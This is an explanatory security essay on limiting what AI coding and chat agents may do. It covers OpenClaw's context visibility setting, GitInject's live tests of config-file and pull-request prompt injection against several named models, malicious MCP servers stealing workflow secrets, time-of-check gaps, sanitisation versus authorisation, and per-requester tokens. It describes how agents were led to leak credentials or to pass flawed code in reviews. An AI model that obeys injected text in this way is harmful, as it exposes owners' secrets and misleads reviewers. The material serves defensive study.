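Many security researchers argue that a model should never be the final check on a serious action. The check has to withstand attackers, who can reword their requests and try again. Their wording can influence the model's answer but not a comparison of account numbers.

The usual reply is that code fails too, and a check that stops most attempts is much better than none. The "[bot]" shortcut in claude-code-action and codex-action was a flaw in ordinary code that any stranger who found it could have used. A model that refused four out of five harmful requests might then have prevented most of the damage. If the code admits the wrong person 1% of the time, the model wrongly complies 17.6% of the time, and the two fail independently, both fail in only about 0.18% of cases.

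This reply is right about accidents and about people who try once. It is much weaker against someone persistent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the 11.7% rate of the best model in the table, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.14%, a typical rate for Chain-of-Authorization against users with the wrong labels, that chance would reach 50% after about 500 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. A model may refuse the same request every time, which would make the figures too high, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. Repeated attempts also give the owner time to notice and ban the account, although a new account on a public service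 may be free.

So the reply gives owners a good reason to train models to refuse, but not to rely on the model alone where a rule is available. An owner can easily write down which account should receive a shop's payouts, or who may publish a release. For those actions, the model's judgement should supplement the rule. Even with a low average failure rate, one mistake could be irreversible, such as a payout sent to the wrong account.

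Other limits are hard to put into code. No permission setting would have captured the difference between suggesting which emails to delete and deleting them, because that limit depended on what the user said that day. The owner can rely on the model to follow such limits or require the agent to ask before acting. Asking every time is slow and, as with approving runs, people may stop reading the requests. A sensible compromise is to let the model decide on actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving an email, and require confirmation for permanent ones.

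There is also a risk that an owner will try a few obvious tricks, see the agent refuse them all, and decide it's safe to give it more access. Those refusals are weak evidence of safety, since Ash also refused the impostor the first time.

OpenAI also considers its ranking insufficient on its own and describes the model's behaviour as one layer of several. For longer tasks, the Model Spec recommends that the agent and the user agree in advance on limits, including which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop, and record them in a structured form that the surrounding platform can enforce. The platform could then refuse a purchase over the spending limit even if someone had persuaded the model to make it.

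## Text the agent reads from people who did not start it

A trigger gate checks the person whose message starts a run. The model also reads other text, such as earlier chat messages, a web page or a contributor's code, and the gate hasn't checked the people who wrote that text. Even if the owner keeps a short and accurate list of permitted senders, the agent may therefore read strangers' words while holding the owner's credentials.

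### Starting a run and being read

OpenClaw has separate names for these two permissions. *Trigger authorisation* determines who can start the agent. *Context visibility* determines what extra text reaches the model, such as quoted messages, thread history and forwarded messages. The sender lists, group policies and mention rules control only the first. A setting called `contextVisibility` controls the second, and it has three values:

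- `all`, the default, keeps the extra text as the gateway received it, whoever wrote it.
- `allowlist` keeps only text from senders whom the owner's lists admit.
- `allowlist_quote` does the same, but also keeps one message that the requester has explicitly quoted or replied to.

By default, a group member who isn't on the sender list can't start the agent, but text they write can still reach the model when someone else starts it. OpenClaw doesn't count this as a bypass of its access controls, and treats reports of it as suggestions for tightening a configuration. That is consistent, because the sender list only controls who can start a run. But an owner who has listed three people could easily believe that only those three people's messages reach the model.

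The earlier test for a rule compared *A*, the people it admits, with *T*, the people the owner doesn't trust with an action. For text, the owner also has to consider *C*, everyone whose words reach the model during a run. If the owner doesn't want to rely on the model to ignore instructions from people in *T*, the run needs to meet a second condition:

*C* ∩ *T* = ∅

Setting `contextVisibility` to `allowlist` brings *C* close to *A* for chat messages. It doesn't affect what the agent fetches with its tools, because it filters only text that the messaging app supplies.

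### A maintainer asks for a summary

Suppose an open-source project runs OpenClaw in a Discord channel that anyone can join. The sender list contains only the project's two maintainers, who can use the assistant to read private files and post messages. Nine strangers write forty messages about an installation problem, and a maintainer then asks the assistant to summarise the thread.

The gate correctly admits the maintainer's request, and the gateway adds the strangers' messages to the context. One of those messages asks the assistant to post the contents of a private file in the channel. The stranger who wrote it couldn't have started the agent, but OpenClaw chooses an agent's tools according to who made the current request, regardless of who else's text is in the prompt. The stranger's message therefore reaches a model that has the maintainer's tools, and whether the agent follows it depends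 on the model.

OpenClaw's option to give different senders different tools doesn't help here. If anything, it makes the maintainers' runs a better target, because those runs have the most authority.

Changing the setting to `allowlist` would keep the strangers' messages away from the model, but the summary would then cover only the maintainers' own messages. `allowlist_quote` would let the model see one message that the maintainer had replied to, which is enough to answer a question about that message but not to summarise forty. The maintainer wants the agent to read what strangers wrote, so the owner has to protect the files another way, for instance by giving the agent fewer tools while it writes the summary.

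### Quoted and fetched text

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even if only the owner can message an agent, the web pages, emails, documents and pasted logs it reads can carry hostile instructions.

A filter has to cover every route by which the program collects text. A gateway may use separate code to fetch the first message of a thread, the message being replied to and the rest of the conversation. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's channel for Matrix, an open chat network. Before version 2026.3.31, the first message of a thread and the text of replied-to messages could reach the model even when the sender list should have excluded the people who wrote them. OSV's *GHSA-8pf2-vj79-4wxg* (2026) records a similar gap in thread history from Microsoft Teams.

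According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation, filtering differed from app to app and the common setting was only planned. The common setting is safer because a programmer who adds a new way of fetching messages doesn't have to write a new filter. OpenClaw now also leaves out the extra text if it encounters a combination of policies it doesn't recognise.

An agent that reviews a GitHub pull request typically reads the request's title, description, comments and changed code, as Microsoft explains. An outsider may have written all of these. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, a method that used such text to make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In response, Google added more warnings to the prompt and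 Anthropic blocked one tool, but Guan argued that both agents still had powerful tools in the same run as the outsider's text.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 GitHub Actions workflows and confirmed 496 cases in which an outsider's text could steer an agent or a later script that used the agent's output (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*).

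They also examined 1,033 actions that projects can reuse in AI workflows, and found that only 21 offered a check on who was calling them. That comparison overstates the problem a little, because most of the actions only return text or don't use a language model at all, and only 160 could do things like edit files or run commands. But even if all 21 checks were among those 160 actions, about 87% of the 160 would have none.

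### Configuration files in a proposed change

Coding agents usually read a file of standing instructions from the project, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`, OpenAI's Codex for `AGENTS.md` and Google's Gemini CLI for `GEMINI.md`. The harness loads the file before the agent starts its task and presents it to the model as guidance from the project's owner. This is reasonable as long as only trusted people can change the file.

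A workflow that reviews a pull request usually begins with a *checkout*, a step that copies the project's files onto the runner. If the workflow copies the version with the proposed changes, an outsider can write the agent's standing instructions by adding or editing the files that contain them. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) call this *config-file injection* in *GitInject*. Training a model to rank its sources of instruction does not help here, because the harness gives the outsider's text the same rank as the owner's.

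Some configuration files also determine which programs run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A project can list MCP servers, the programs that provide those tools, in a file named `.mcp.json`. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* describes how claude-code-action checked out the proposed version of a project and enabled every server in that file. An outsider could therefore open a pull request that listed their own program, then wait for somebody with write access to ask Claude about the pull request. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, the outsider's code could then have stolen the workflow's API keys and tokens.

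The trigger gate worked correctly in this case, since the person who started the agent was authorised to do so. A more cautious model would not have been a reliable defence, because the harness had enabled the program before the model read anything.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, the action now restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder from the *base branch*, the project's branch that the contributor wants to change. Anthropic's documentation warns that claude-code-base-action, a simpler component for building custom workflows, neither restores the configuration nor checks who started the run.

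### GitInject's tests on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built software, also called GitInject, that creates a temporary GitHub repository and installs a real workflow in it. The software then submits a pull request, issue or comment containing an attack, lets GitHub run the workflow, checks what the agent did and deletes the repository. The attacker in these tests could contribute only as any outsider can, and had no access to the project's main branch or its secrets.

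No maintainer approved the runs in advance. Isbarov and colleagues point out that requiring approval prevents these attacks only when the maintainer refuses it, because the agent reads the same text in an approved run as in an automatic one.

They tried eleven kinds of attack on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks didn't suit some workflows, which left 23 combinations. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one of the models tested:

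| What the attack tried to do | Succeeded | Tried |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain credentials | 5 | 10 |
| Make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw | 5 | 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 | 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

In one test of a code-review agent, a pull request added a security module that compared secret values in an unsafe way. Claude reported the flaw when the pull request contained nothing else. When it also contained a `CLAUDE.md` file that put such comparisons outside the scope of the review, Claude described them as correct. Removing the agent's shell access would not have prevented this, because the attack only needed the agent to leave the flaw out of its review.

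The next table compares attacks delivered in the text of a pull request or issue with those delivered in a configuration file. It leaves out the attacks on the owner's bill and some tests of Cline. Each figure is the number of attacks that succeeded, out of the number that applied to that model.

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
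| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but four of those six followed both attacks in configuration files. For the seven models that followed the files, Isbarov and colleagues also tested identical instructions in the configuration file and in the pull request's description. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the instruction worked in the file and failed in the description. The wording mattered little, since ten paraphrases of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 all succeeded in the file and all failed in the description.

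These paired tests are strong evidence that the harness's treatment of the file caused the difference, because the model, workflow and instruction were the same each time. They are much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, because Isbarov and colleagues ran each test only five times, and no successes in five runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 43%.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, unlike their predecessors, so models released since the test may do better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both, so an owner can't count on an upgrade to solve the problem. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the problem will outlast particular fixes, because an agent that could freely disregard the project's instruction file would defeat the purpose of having one.

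The trigger also affects who is at risk. Isbarov and colleagues changed Google's workflow to use an event that supplies the project's secrets even when a pull request comes from a fork, an option that Google documents with a security warning. Without that change, GitHub would have withheld the secrets, which normally include the key for the model. GitHub doesn't withhold them when a maintainer starts the agent by commenting on the outsider's pull request.

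Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another site for hosting code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Configuration files worked in all five runs of each attack on both sites. Instructions in the pull request's description failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but obtained a token in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face agent didn't separate the contributor's description from the owner's instructions.

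### Why simulated tests gave different answers

Researchers often test agents with simulated tools, which are cheaper and safer than real ones. To find out how well these tests predict what happens on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to three benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They compared the results with live runs of 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The live attacks succeeded for 14 of the 69 combinations.

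| Benchmark | Real successes it detected (of 14) | Failures it counted as successes (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live runs more often than AgentDojo only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. An owner relying on either one would have concluded that all of these workflows were safe.

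The benchmarks missed attacks because their simulated computers lacked things that exist on a real runner. GitHub's checkout step normally saves the repository's token in a file. In a simulation without that file, the model could follow an instruction to read it and get nothing back, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also counted as successful some attacks that would have failed on a real runner, where a sandbox hides certain credentials and blocks connections to outside sites.

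GitHub's rules about events can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack on a workflow that repairs failing tests. The attack succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When it was tried from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub left out a detail that the workflow's condition required.

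None of this makes the three benchmarks bad at what they were designed for, and a simulator that copied these features of the runner would presumably do better. For an owner, the practical lesson is to test the real workflow from an account with no special access.

### Text that changes after approval

A third problem is the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*, when somebody can change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. With agents, a maintainer may approve a run after reading one version of a text, and somebody may edit the text before the agent reads it.

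Jha found a flaw of this kind in claude-code-action. A collaborator who couldn't start the agent could get a later comment into a run that a maintainer had already authorised. Jha argues that approving a run should also determine which text the run may use.

Code can change in the same way. A workflow that fetches a pull request by its number gets the latest version, which may include changes the contributor uploaded after the approval. Git, which GitHub is built on, gives each saved version, or *commit*, an identifier calculated from its contents, so fetching a commit by its identifier always gets the same files. Anthropic's example of how to read a pull request's files uses the identifier from GitHub's notice of the event.

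This still leaves a small gap, because a contributor could upload a new version after the maintainer finishes reading but before the maintainer adds the label that starts the agent. GitHub's notice would then identify a version that nobody had read. It would be safer if the maintainer named the commit they had read when approving, and the workflow ran only if that was still the latest commit.

### What the remedies cost

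Loading configuration only from a trusted branch is the least disruptive remedy. For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic recommends keeping the base branch in the main folder and, if the agent needs the proposed files, putting them in a subfolder. The project can no longer test a contributor's changes to the instruction file before merging them, but few maintainers would miss this. Some harnesses also search subfolders for configuration, so the owner should check that the agent ignores those files. The remedy does not protect against a harmful instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

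Deleting known configuration files from the proposed version is less reliable, because the companies that make the agents keep adding new kinds. During the GitInject study, the kinds grew from Markdown files to include custom commands in another format and custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test the newer kinds, but a filter for Markdown files would miss them and would also remove legitimate documentation from the review.

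An agent that reads only the text as it stood at approval misses later corrections. If someone who reported a bug adds the missing error message five minutes after a maintainer approves the run, the agent won't see it until a maintainer approves another run. This is a minor inconvenience for an agent that changes code, but it would be tedious in a conversation where people add details as they go.

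Filtering text by author hampers some tasks much more than others. Claude-code-action lets a project list the people whose comments reach Claude. Maintainers who want the agent to carry out a plan they have agreed among themselves lose little by hiding everyone else's comments, but the same filter would leave an agent that sorts bug reports from the public with nothing to read.

An author filter lets a stranger's message through if a maintainer pastes it into a comment, because the comment is under the maintainer's name. A filter on comments also doesn't cover the contributor's code, which a reviewing agent has to read.

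Isbarov and colleagues measured several defences against nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. They also checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviewing tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the repository token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
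| Remove Markdown files from the proposed version | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| The token, tool and Markdown defences together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three and the limit to trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

The table covers only five tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of how much each defence interferes with the agent's normal work. The first defence is still worth adopting, because it takes one line in the workflow and didn't interfere with any task in the test. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack, since all of them came from outsiders, but it also left outsiders' work unreviewed. Preventing the agent from merging changes limited the damage but didn't stop the misleading reviews.

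For projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown defences. Two attacks remain. One runs up the project's bill, by up to $1.11 for each pull request in their test with Claude Opus 4.7. The other uses the pull request's description to get the agent to approve a bad change. Refusing outsiders' pull requests stopped that second attack in the test, but a project that wants to accept them still needs a person to review the changes the agent approves.

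## Sanitising input and authorising actions are different jobs

An agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, so many projects clean the text. Cleaning can remove hidden instructions and stop a script from running a stranger's words as a command, but it can't establish whether the stranger is entitled to what they ask for. Programmers confused these two jobs long before AI agents existed, and the older cases show the difference clearly.

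### Four techniques

According to *Validate All Inputs*, from the software security community OWASP, *input validation* ensures that only properly formatted data enters a program. For example, a bank's website might reject an account number that contains letters. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw. Its entry on poor input validation, *CWE-20*, uses "input validation" only for checks that leave the input unchanged, but notes that many people use the term for almost any way of making input safe.

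*Sanitisation* changes input so that a later component cannot treat it as a command, usually by removing the dangerous parts. *Output encoding* keeps the whole input but replaces characters that have a special meaning for the component receiving it. On a web page, for instance, "<" begins a formatting instruction, so a program replaces it with a code that the browser displays as "<". OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends encoding when a site should show text exactly as someone typed it. If users need to format their own text, encoding would break the formatting, so OWASP recommends sanitisation.

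The surname O'Reilly shows why validating input may not be enough. It is a common name, so it passes validation. But database queries use the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends, so pasting the name directly into a query is unsafe. MITRE's *CWE-116* points out that removing the apostrophe might make the query safer but would record the wrong name.

None of these techniques checks who sent the input, which is the job of authorisation. MITRE's catalogue has separate entries for programs that don't make this check (*CWE-862*) and programs that make it incorrectly (*CWE-863*). An example of the second is the old rule in claude-code-action that accepted any account name ending in "[bot]".

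| Technique | What the program does | CWE entry for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Accepts or rejects input without changing it | CWE-20 |
| Sanitisation | Removes or alters dangerous parts of the input | CWE-790 |
| Output encoding | Rewrites special characters to suit the component that receives them | CWE-116 |
| Authorisation | Checks whether this principal may have this done | CWE-862 for no check, CWE-863 for a wrong one |

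### A clean request from the wrong person

One of MITRE's examples of missing authorisation is a message board where users can write to each other privately. The program asks for a password, checks that the requested message number is a number, and encodes the message before displaying it. But it never checks that the message was addressed to the person requesting it, so anyone with an account can read other people's messages by requesting different numbers. Better sanitising wouldn't help, because a message number looks the same whoever sends it. The fix is to compare the message's addressee with the logged-in user.

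OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* gives a similar example of a bank customer who changes the account number in a web address. OWASP says that making the numbers hard to guess is not enough, because a customer who learned another account's number could still open that account.

A program can also make the opposite mistake of authorising a request correctly but failing to encode it. In another of MITRE's examples, a chat website lets everyone post messages but lets only administrators ban people. The website checks each command and passes it to a server, which accepts several commands on one line if a particular character separates them. Because the website doesn't encode that character, an ordinary user can hide a ban command in a chat message that the website correctly allows, and the server will carry out the ban.

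An agent can have the same flaw. If the program around the model checks only a tool's name, and the tool then treats its argument as several commands, the program has approved commands it never checked. Authorisation therefore needs an unambiguous request, which is one reason to sanitise the input as well.

MITRE's example of a wrong check is a medical records site that stores each user's role in a cookie, which is data kept by the user's browser. Users can edit their cookies, so they can give themselves a role that is allowed to read patients' records. Ash, the agent that accepted a new display name as proof of ownership, made much the same mistake.

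MITRE also warns that authorisation flaws can arise when developers adapt a single-user program for many users. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw is exposed to this risk once its owner opens it to strangers, because it had little need to distinguish between requesters when only the owner used it.

### Why a parameterised query works

*SQL injection* is an attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. SQL is the language that most databases use for queries. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* illustrates the flaw with a program that looks up a customer's balance by joining the customer's name to the text of a query. If the customer is called O'Reilly, a query built this way becomes:

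`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Reilly'`

The database treats the apostrophe after the "O" as the end of the name and tries to interpret the rest as SQL. An honest customer gets an error, but an attacker can write the rest as valid SQL that changes what the query does.

A *parameterised query* has a placeholder where the name would go:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

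The program supplies the name separately, and the database compares it with the stored names. If someone types SQL into the form, the database only searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

This works because the database determines the query's structure before it uses the customer's text. Let *q* be the developer's text and *x* the customer's. If the program joins them, the database works out the structure from *q* + *x*, so *x* can change it. With a placeholder, the structure depends on *q* alone and *x* can only be a value, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate what an attacker might type. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of encoding every input by hand, because it can't guarantee that this will stop every attack.

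A placeholder in a query can hold a customer's name but not a table name or a sort direction. For the latter two, OWASP advises developers to compare the input with a fixed list and insert their own text for the matching entry, so the query contains only words the developer wrote.

Even a correctly built query doesn't check whether the requester is authorised. MITRE's first example of missing authorisation is a function that looks up employees with a parameterised query, which is safe from SQL injection but returns any employee's record to anyone who asks. OWASP warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to see but the attacker is not. This is the confused deputy problem again, even though the input is clean.

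### Why a prompt has no placeholder

David C warns that security professionals who know SQL injection often assume prompt injection is the same kind of problem. In both, a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. But a database treats instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference by fixing the structure of the instructions before the untrusted text fills a placeholder. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. It doesn't fix the structure of the instructions first, so a developer has nowhere to put a placeholder.

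Message roles, which mark text as system, developer or user, don't separate instructions from data as strictly as placeholders in a database query do. A database's code makes it impossible for a parameter to act as a command, whereas a model has only learned to give some roles more weight. David C describes this kind of training, along with detecting attacks and marking text as data, as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it.

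Advice borrowed from older software can therefore mislead. GitHub can paste an issue's title into a workflow's script before the *shell*, the program that runs commands, processes it, so the title could be run as a command. The standard fix is to put the title in an *environment variable*, a named value that the shell treats as text. *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, part of the documentation for the workflow scanner sisaku, recommends the same fix for prompts, on the grounds that the model then receives the title "as data rather than as instruction".

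That is true of the shell but not of the model. To sort the issue, the agent has to read the variable, which puts the title in its context like any other text. The change still helps somewhat because it moves the stranger's words out of the developer's prompt and into the result of a tool call, which models have learned to trust less. sisaku also advises owners to limit the agent's tools.

sisaku also offers the option of reducing the title to letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, with a limit of 200 characters. This would protect many scripts, but an instruction in plain English needs nothing more than letters and spaces. The filter would also delete the slashes, brackets and quotation marks that bug reports often need.

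### What claude-code-action removes

Wiz published the function that claude-code-action used to clean text from GitHub. It had seven steps:

1. Remove HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Remove the descriptions attached to images.
4. Remove the titles attached to links.
5. Remove hidden attributes, extra details inside formatting tags that readers don't normally see.
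6. Convert characters written as HTML codes into a standard form.
7. Blank out anything that looks like a GitHub access token.

The first five steps remove text that a model would receive but a person looking at the page would probably miss. They are most useful when a maintainer reads an issue before approving a run, because the agent then receives much the same text as the maintainer read.

This can remove useful content. An image's description may be the only account of a screenshot that a model can't view, and some writing systems use invisible characters to join or separate letters. For an agent that sorts issues, the loss seems minor.

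The last step protects secrets and doesn't check for instructions. It covers only GitHub's tokens, so it would miss a cloud service key. Wiz found that some set-up steps leave such keys in ordinary files on the runner, where models are less likely to treat them as sensitive.

A sanitising function can't remove an instruction written in plain words. If an issue asks the agent to change a page of documentation, the request is visible, grammatical and free of special characters, and an honest user may write the same thing. In the case Microsoft described, the malicious issue looked like a feature request. It differed from a maintainer's request in that its author lacked authority, which sanitising the text can't reveal.

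Wiz calls the function a partial effort and says that no complete mitigation exists. It advises assuming that anyone who controls an agent's input will eventually succeed in injecting instructions, and limiting the damage they could do.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

An owner can also add a *detector*, a program or second model that tries to recognise and block hostile text. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker keeps changing the text until the detector lets it through. This is the relevant threat for an agent with valuable credentials, but a detector's score on a fixed set of known attacks doesn't measure how well it resists adaptive ones.

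OWASP calls web application firewalls, which block known attack strings, unreliable against malicious scripts in web pages because people regularly find new ways round them. Malicious prompts are even easier to reword to get past a filter, because prompts don't have to follow strict rules as code does.

Two experiments described earlier support this. The reworded attacks that Isbarov and colleagues put in configuration files all succeeded, although none were written to get past a filter. The late comment in Jha's test would be even harder to detect, because it contained no instruction.

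Public projects publish their workflows, so an attacker can copy one and test text against the copy where the owner can't see it, as in the documentation case. By the time the owner sees an attempt, the attacker may already know that it works.

Detectors also make mistakes about harmless text. Suppose a project receives 1,000 issues a week, of which five are hostile, and its detector catches 90% of hostile issues and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies widely:

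- It catches 4.5 hostile issues a week on average and misses one about every two weeks.
- It flags about 20 harmless issues a week, so roughly four in five of its warnings are false.

Maintainers who see mostly false warnings may stop reading them. Blocking flagged issues automatically would spare maintainers from reading warnings but would also lose some genuine reports. A researcher who reports a prompt injection flaw may quote hostile text, so the detector could block a report that the project needs.

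Detectors are better used to raise alarms. MITRE says that lists of forbidden input can help detect attacks, although programs shouldn't rely on them alone. David C recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls, and investigating calls that fail. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed calls may reveal them before an attack succeeds.

### Checking the model's output

The model's reply goes to ordinary software, such as a shell, database or web browser. Each of these has a fixed grammar, so a program can check or encode the reply as it would text from a web form. This protects the receiving software even if a stranger controls the model, because the check doesn't depend on why the model produced the reply.

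*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's ten main risks for applications built on language models to entries in the CWE catalogue. It places unsafe handling of a model's output under CWE-116, the encoding entry, and "excessive agency", which means letting a model do too much, under CWE-862, the entry for missing authorisation. It maps prompt injection to several entries, including the one for SQL injection and a separate one for prompts. David C would probably object to the SQL comparison if developers took it to mean that the same fix would work for both. The mapping is still a useful reminder that fixing one of these weaknesses leaves the others in place.

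Suppose an agent reads each new issue and replies with one of six labels: bug, feature, question, documentation, duplicate or security. The agent has no tools, and a script applies the label. A careful script would work like this:

1. Remove any spaces around the reply and change it to lower case.
2. Compare the whole reply with the six labels.
3. If it matches one, apply the script's own copy of that label.
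4. If it doesn't, apply nothing and leave the issue for a person.

This follows MITRE's advice to accept only known good values. In MITRE's example, a program that expects a colour should reject "boat", even though the word contains only ordinary letters. Using the script's own copy of the label follows OWASP's advice on table names and keeps the model's text out of the command.

Suppose the script pastes the model's reply into a shell command, for instance to post it as a comment. Many characters have special meanings in the shell, including the semicolon, which ends one command and lets another begin. A stranger who influences the reply could therefore make the runner execute a command, even though the agent has no tools. Security researchers use the term *taint path* for a route like this from an untrusted person's text to a prompt, tool or script. Wang and colleagues included scripts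 like this one in their search of GitHub workflows.

Encoding the reply helps only if the encoding suits the shell. In one of MITRE's examples, a programmer encodes a username for a web page and then uses it in a shell command. The web encoding turns an apostrophe into a code that ends in a semicolon, which can start a new command in the shell. OWASP advises programmers to encode data as close as possible to the point of use, because when a name first arrives, they can't know whether it will end up in a page, a script or a database. Cleaning input before it reaches the model makes the destination even harder to predict, since the model may rewrite everything.

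A script that posts free text should therefore keep that text out of the shell command. It can send the reply to GitHub as the contents of a comment field, where no shell will interpret it. This prevents the reply from running as a command, but the comment may still contain a false statement or a harmful link.

The check on the six labels is much stronger, because even a stranger who completely controlled the model could only make it apply one of those labels or none. They could still choose the wrong label, for example by marking spam as a security problem or a real security report as a question.

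An agent limited to a few possible results can still leak information. With seven possible results, each issue can reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the model could read a 200-bit secret, someone who controlled the model could in principle recover the secret from the labels on 72 issues. The labelling agent should therefore have no access to secrets, however strict the check on its reply.

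A valid label isn't necessarily an authorised one. If a seventh label starts an agent that can change code, the script may let any stranger start that agent. The list is enough authorisation only if the owner would let any stranger cause every result on it. Otherwise, the script also has to check who opened the issue. Similarly, a program can check that a refund amount is a number below a limit, but that doesn't show that the customer is owed the money.

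### Whether cleaning the input is worth the trouble

The case against cleaning prompts is that it doesn't provide the guarantee that security normally requires. Unlike a parameterised query, which stops SQL injection whatever an attacker types, a prompt filter blocks some wording only until the attacker finds an alternative. It may also make owners overconfident, so that they give the agent a publishing key they would otherwise withhold. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

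Cleaning input may still be useful, even though these arguments count against relying on it. David C accepts that making injection harder reduces the risk. Many people who attack public projects will presumably copy known injection text instead of writing their own, and a simple filter may stop some of them.

The case for sanitising input is also stronger for some methods than for others. Removing text that people can't see is a well-defined task that ordinary code does well, and it makes a maintainer's approval more reliable. A detector, however, has to guess what the writer intended. It is reasonable to turn on hidden-text removal almost everywhere and to be more selective about detectors, which cost money and block honest people.

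Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes one sensible arrangement. The security company's server, which lets agents manage its products, cleans all text in every tool result. Much of this text comes from descriptions that a customer's administrators can edit, where an attacker or a careless administrator could have put hidden instructions. Zscaler presents the cleaning as an addition to its network and login protections. GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) gave similar advice about ordinary software, calling input validation probably the best habit a developer can adopt but only a secondary defence against injection.

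An owner can judge how much an agent depends on input sanitising by assuming the filter has failed completely. If a stranger could then only mislabel an issue, the filter is an easy way to reduce nuisance. If the stranger could publish a release, the owner should remove that permission or require an authorisation check, because even with a better filter the stranger could still publish whenever it failed. David C adds that if an owner can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

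## Limiting what the agent may do for each requester

An owner who assumes every filter will eventually fail has to limit what the agent can do when one does. An agent that serves the public also needs limits specific to each requester, because each customer should be able to see only their own orders.

### One request, three designs

Suppose a shop gives logged-in customers a support agent with tools to look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Customer A asks for the details of order 1042, which belongs to customer B.

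The easiest design gives the agent a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, with permission to read every order. The database returns B's order because the service account may read it, so only the model's judgement protects B. This is the confused deputy problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models obeyed injected text, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. The service account does keep the agent out of systems it can't open, such as payroll. But the database's log will name only the service account, so the shop may struggle to find out who obtained B's order.

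The shop could instead limit the agent to A's own rights. When A logs in, the shop issues a token that names A and expires after a few minutes. The program around the model attaches this token to every call, and the order service returns only orders belonging to the customer named in the token. A's request for order 1042 then fails even if A completely controls the model, because the model never handles the token.

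The token doesn't protect A from other people, though. If a seller hides instructions in a delivery note on A's order, the agent might follow them and change A's address, which A's token permits. The token also can't authorise refunds, because customers have no right to pay themselves from the shop's account, so the refund tool has to use the shop's authority.

A policy check outside the model handles refunds better. Before each tool call, ordinary code takes customer A's identity from the login, looks up who owns the order and refuses the call if it isn't A. It can also cap a refund at what A paid, or require A to confirm a new address on the website. But the check protects only the calls that pass through it, and only if its rules are right. For example, if it takes the customer number from the model's output instead of the login, A may be able to make the model supply another customer's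 number.

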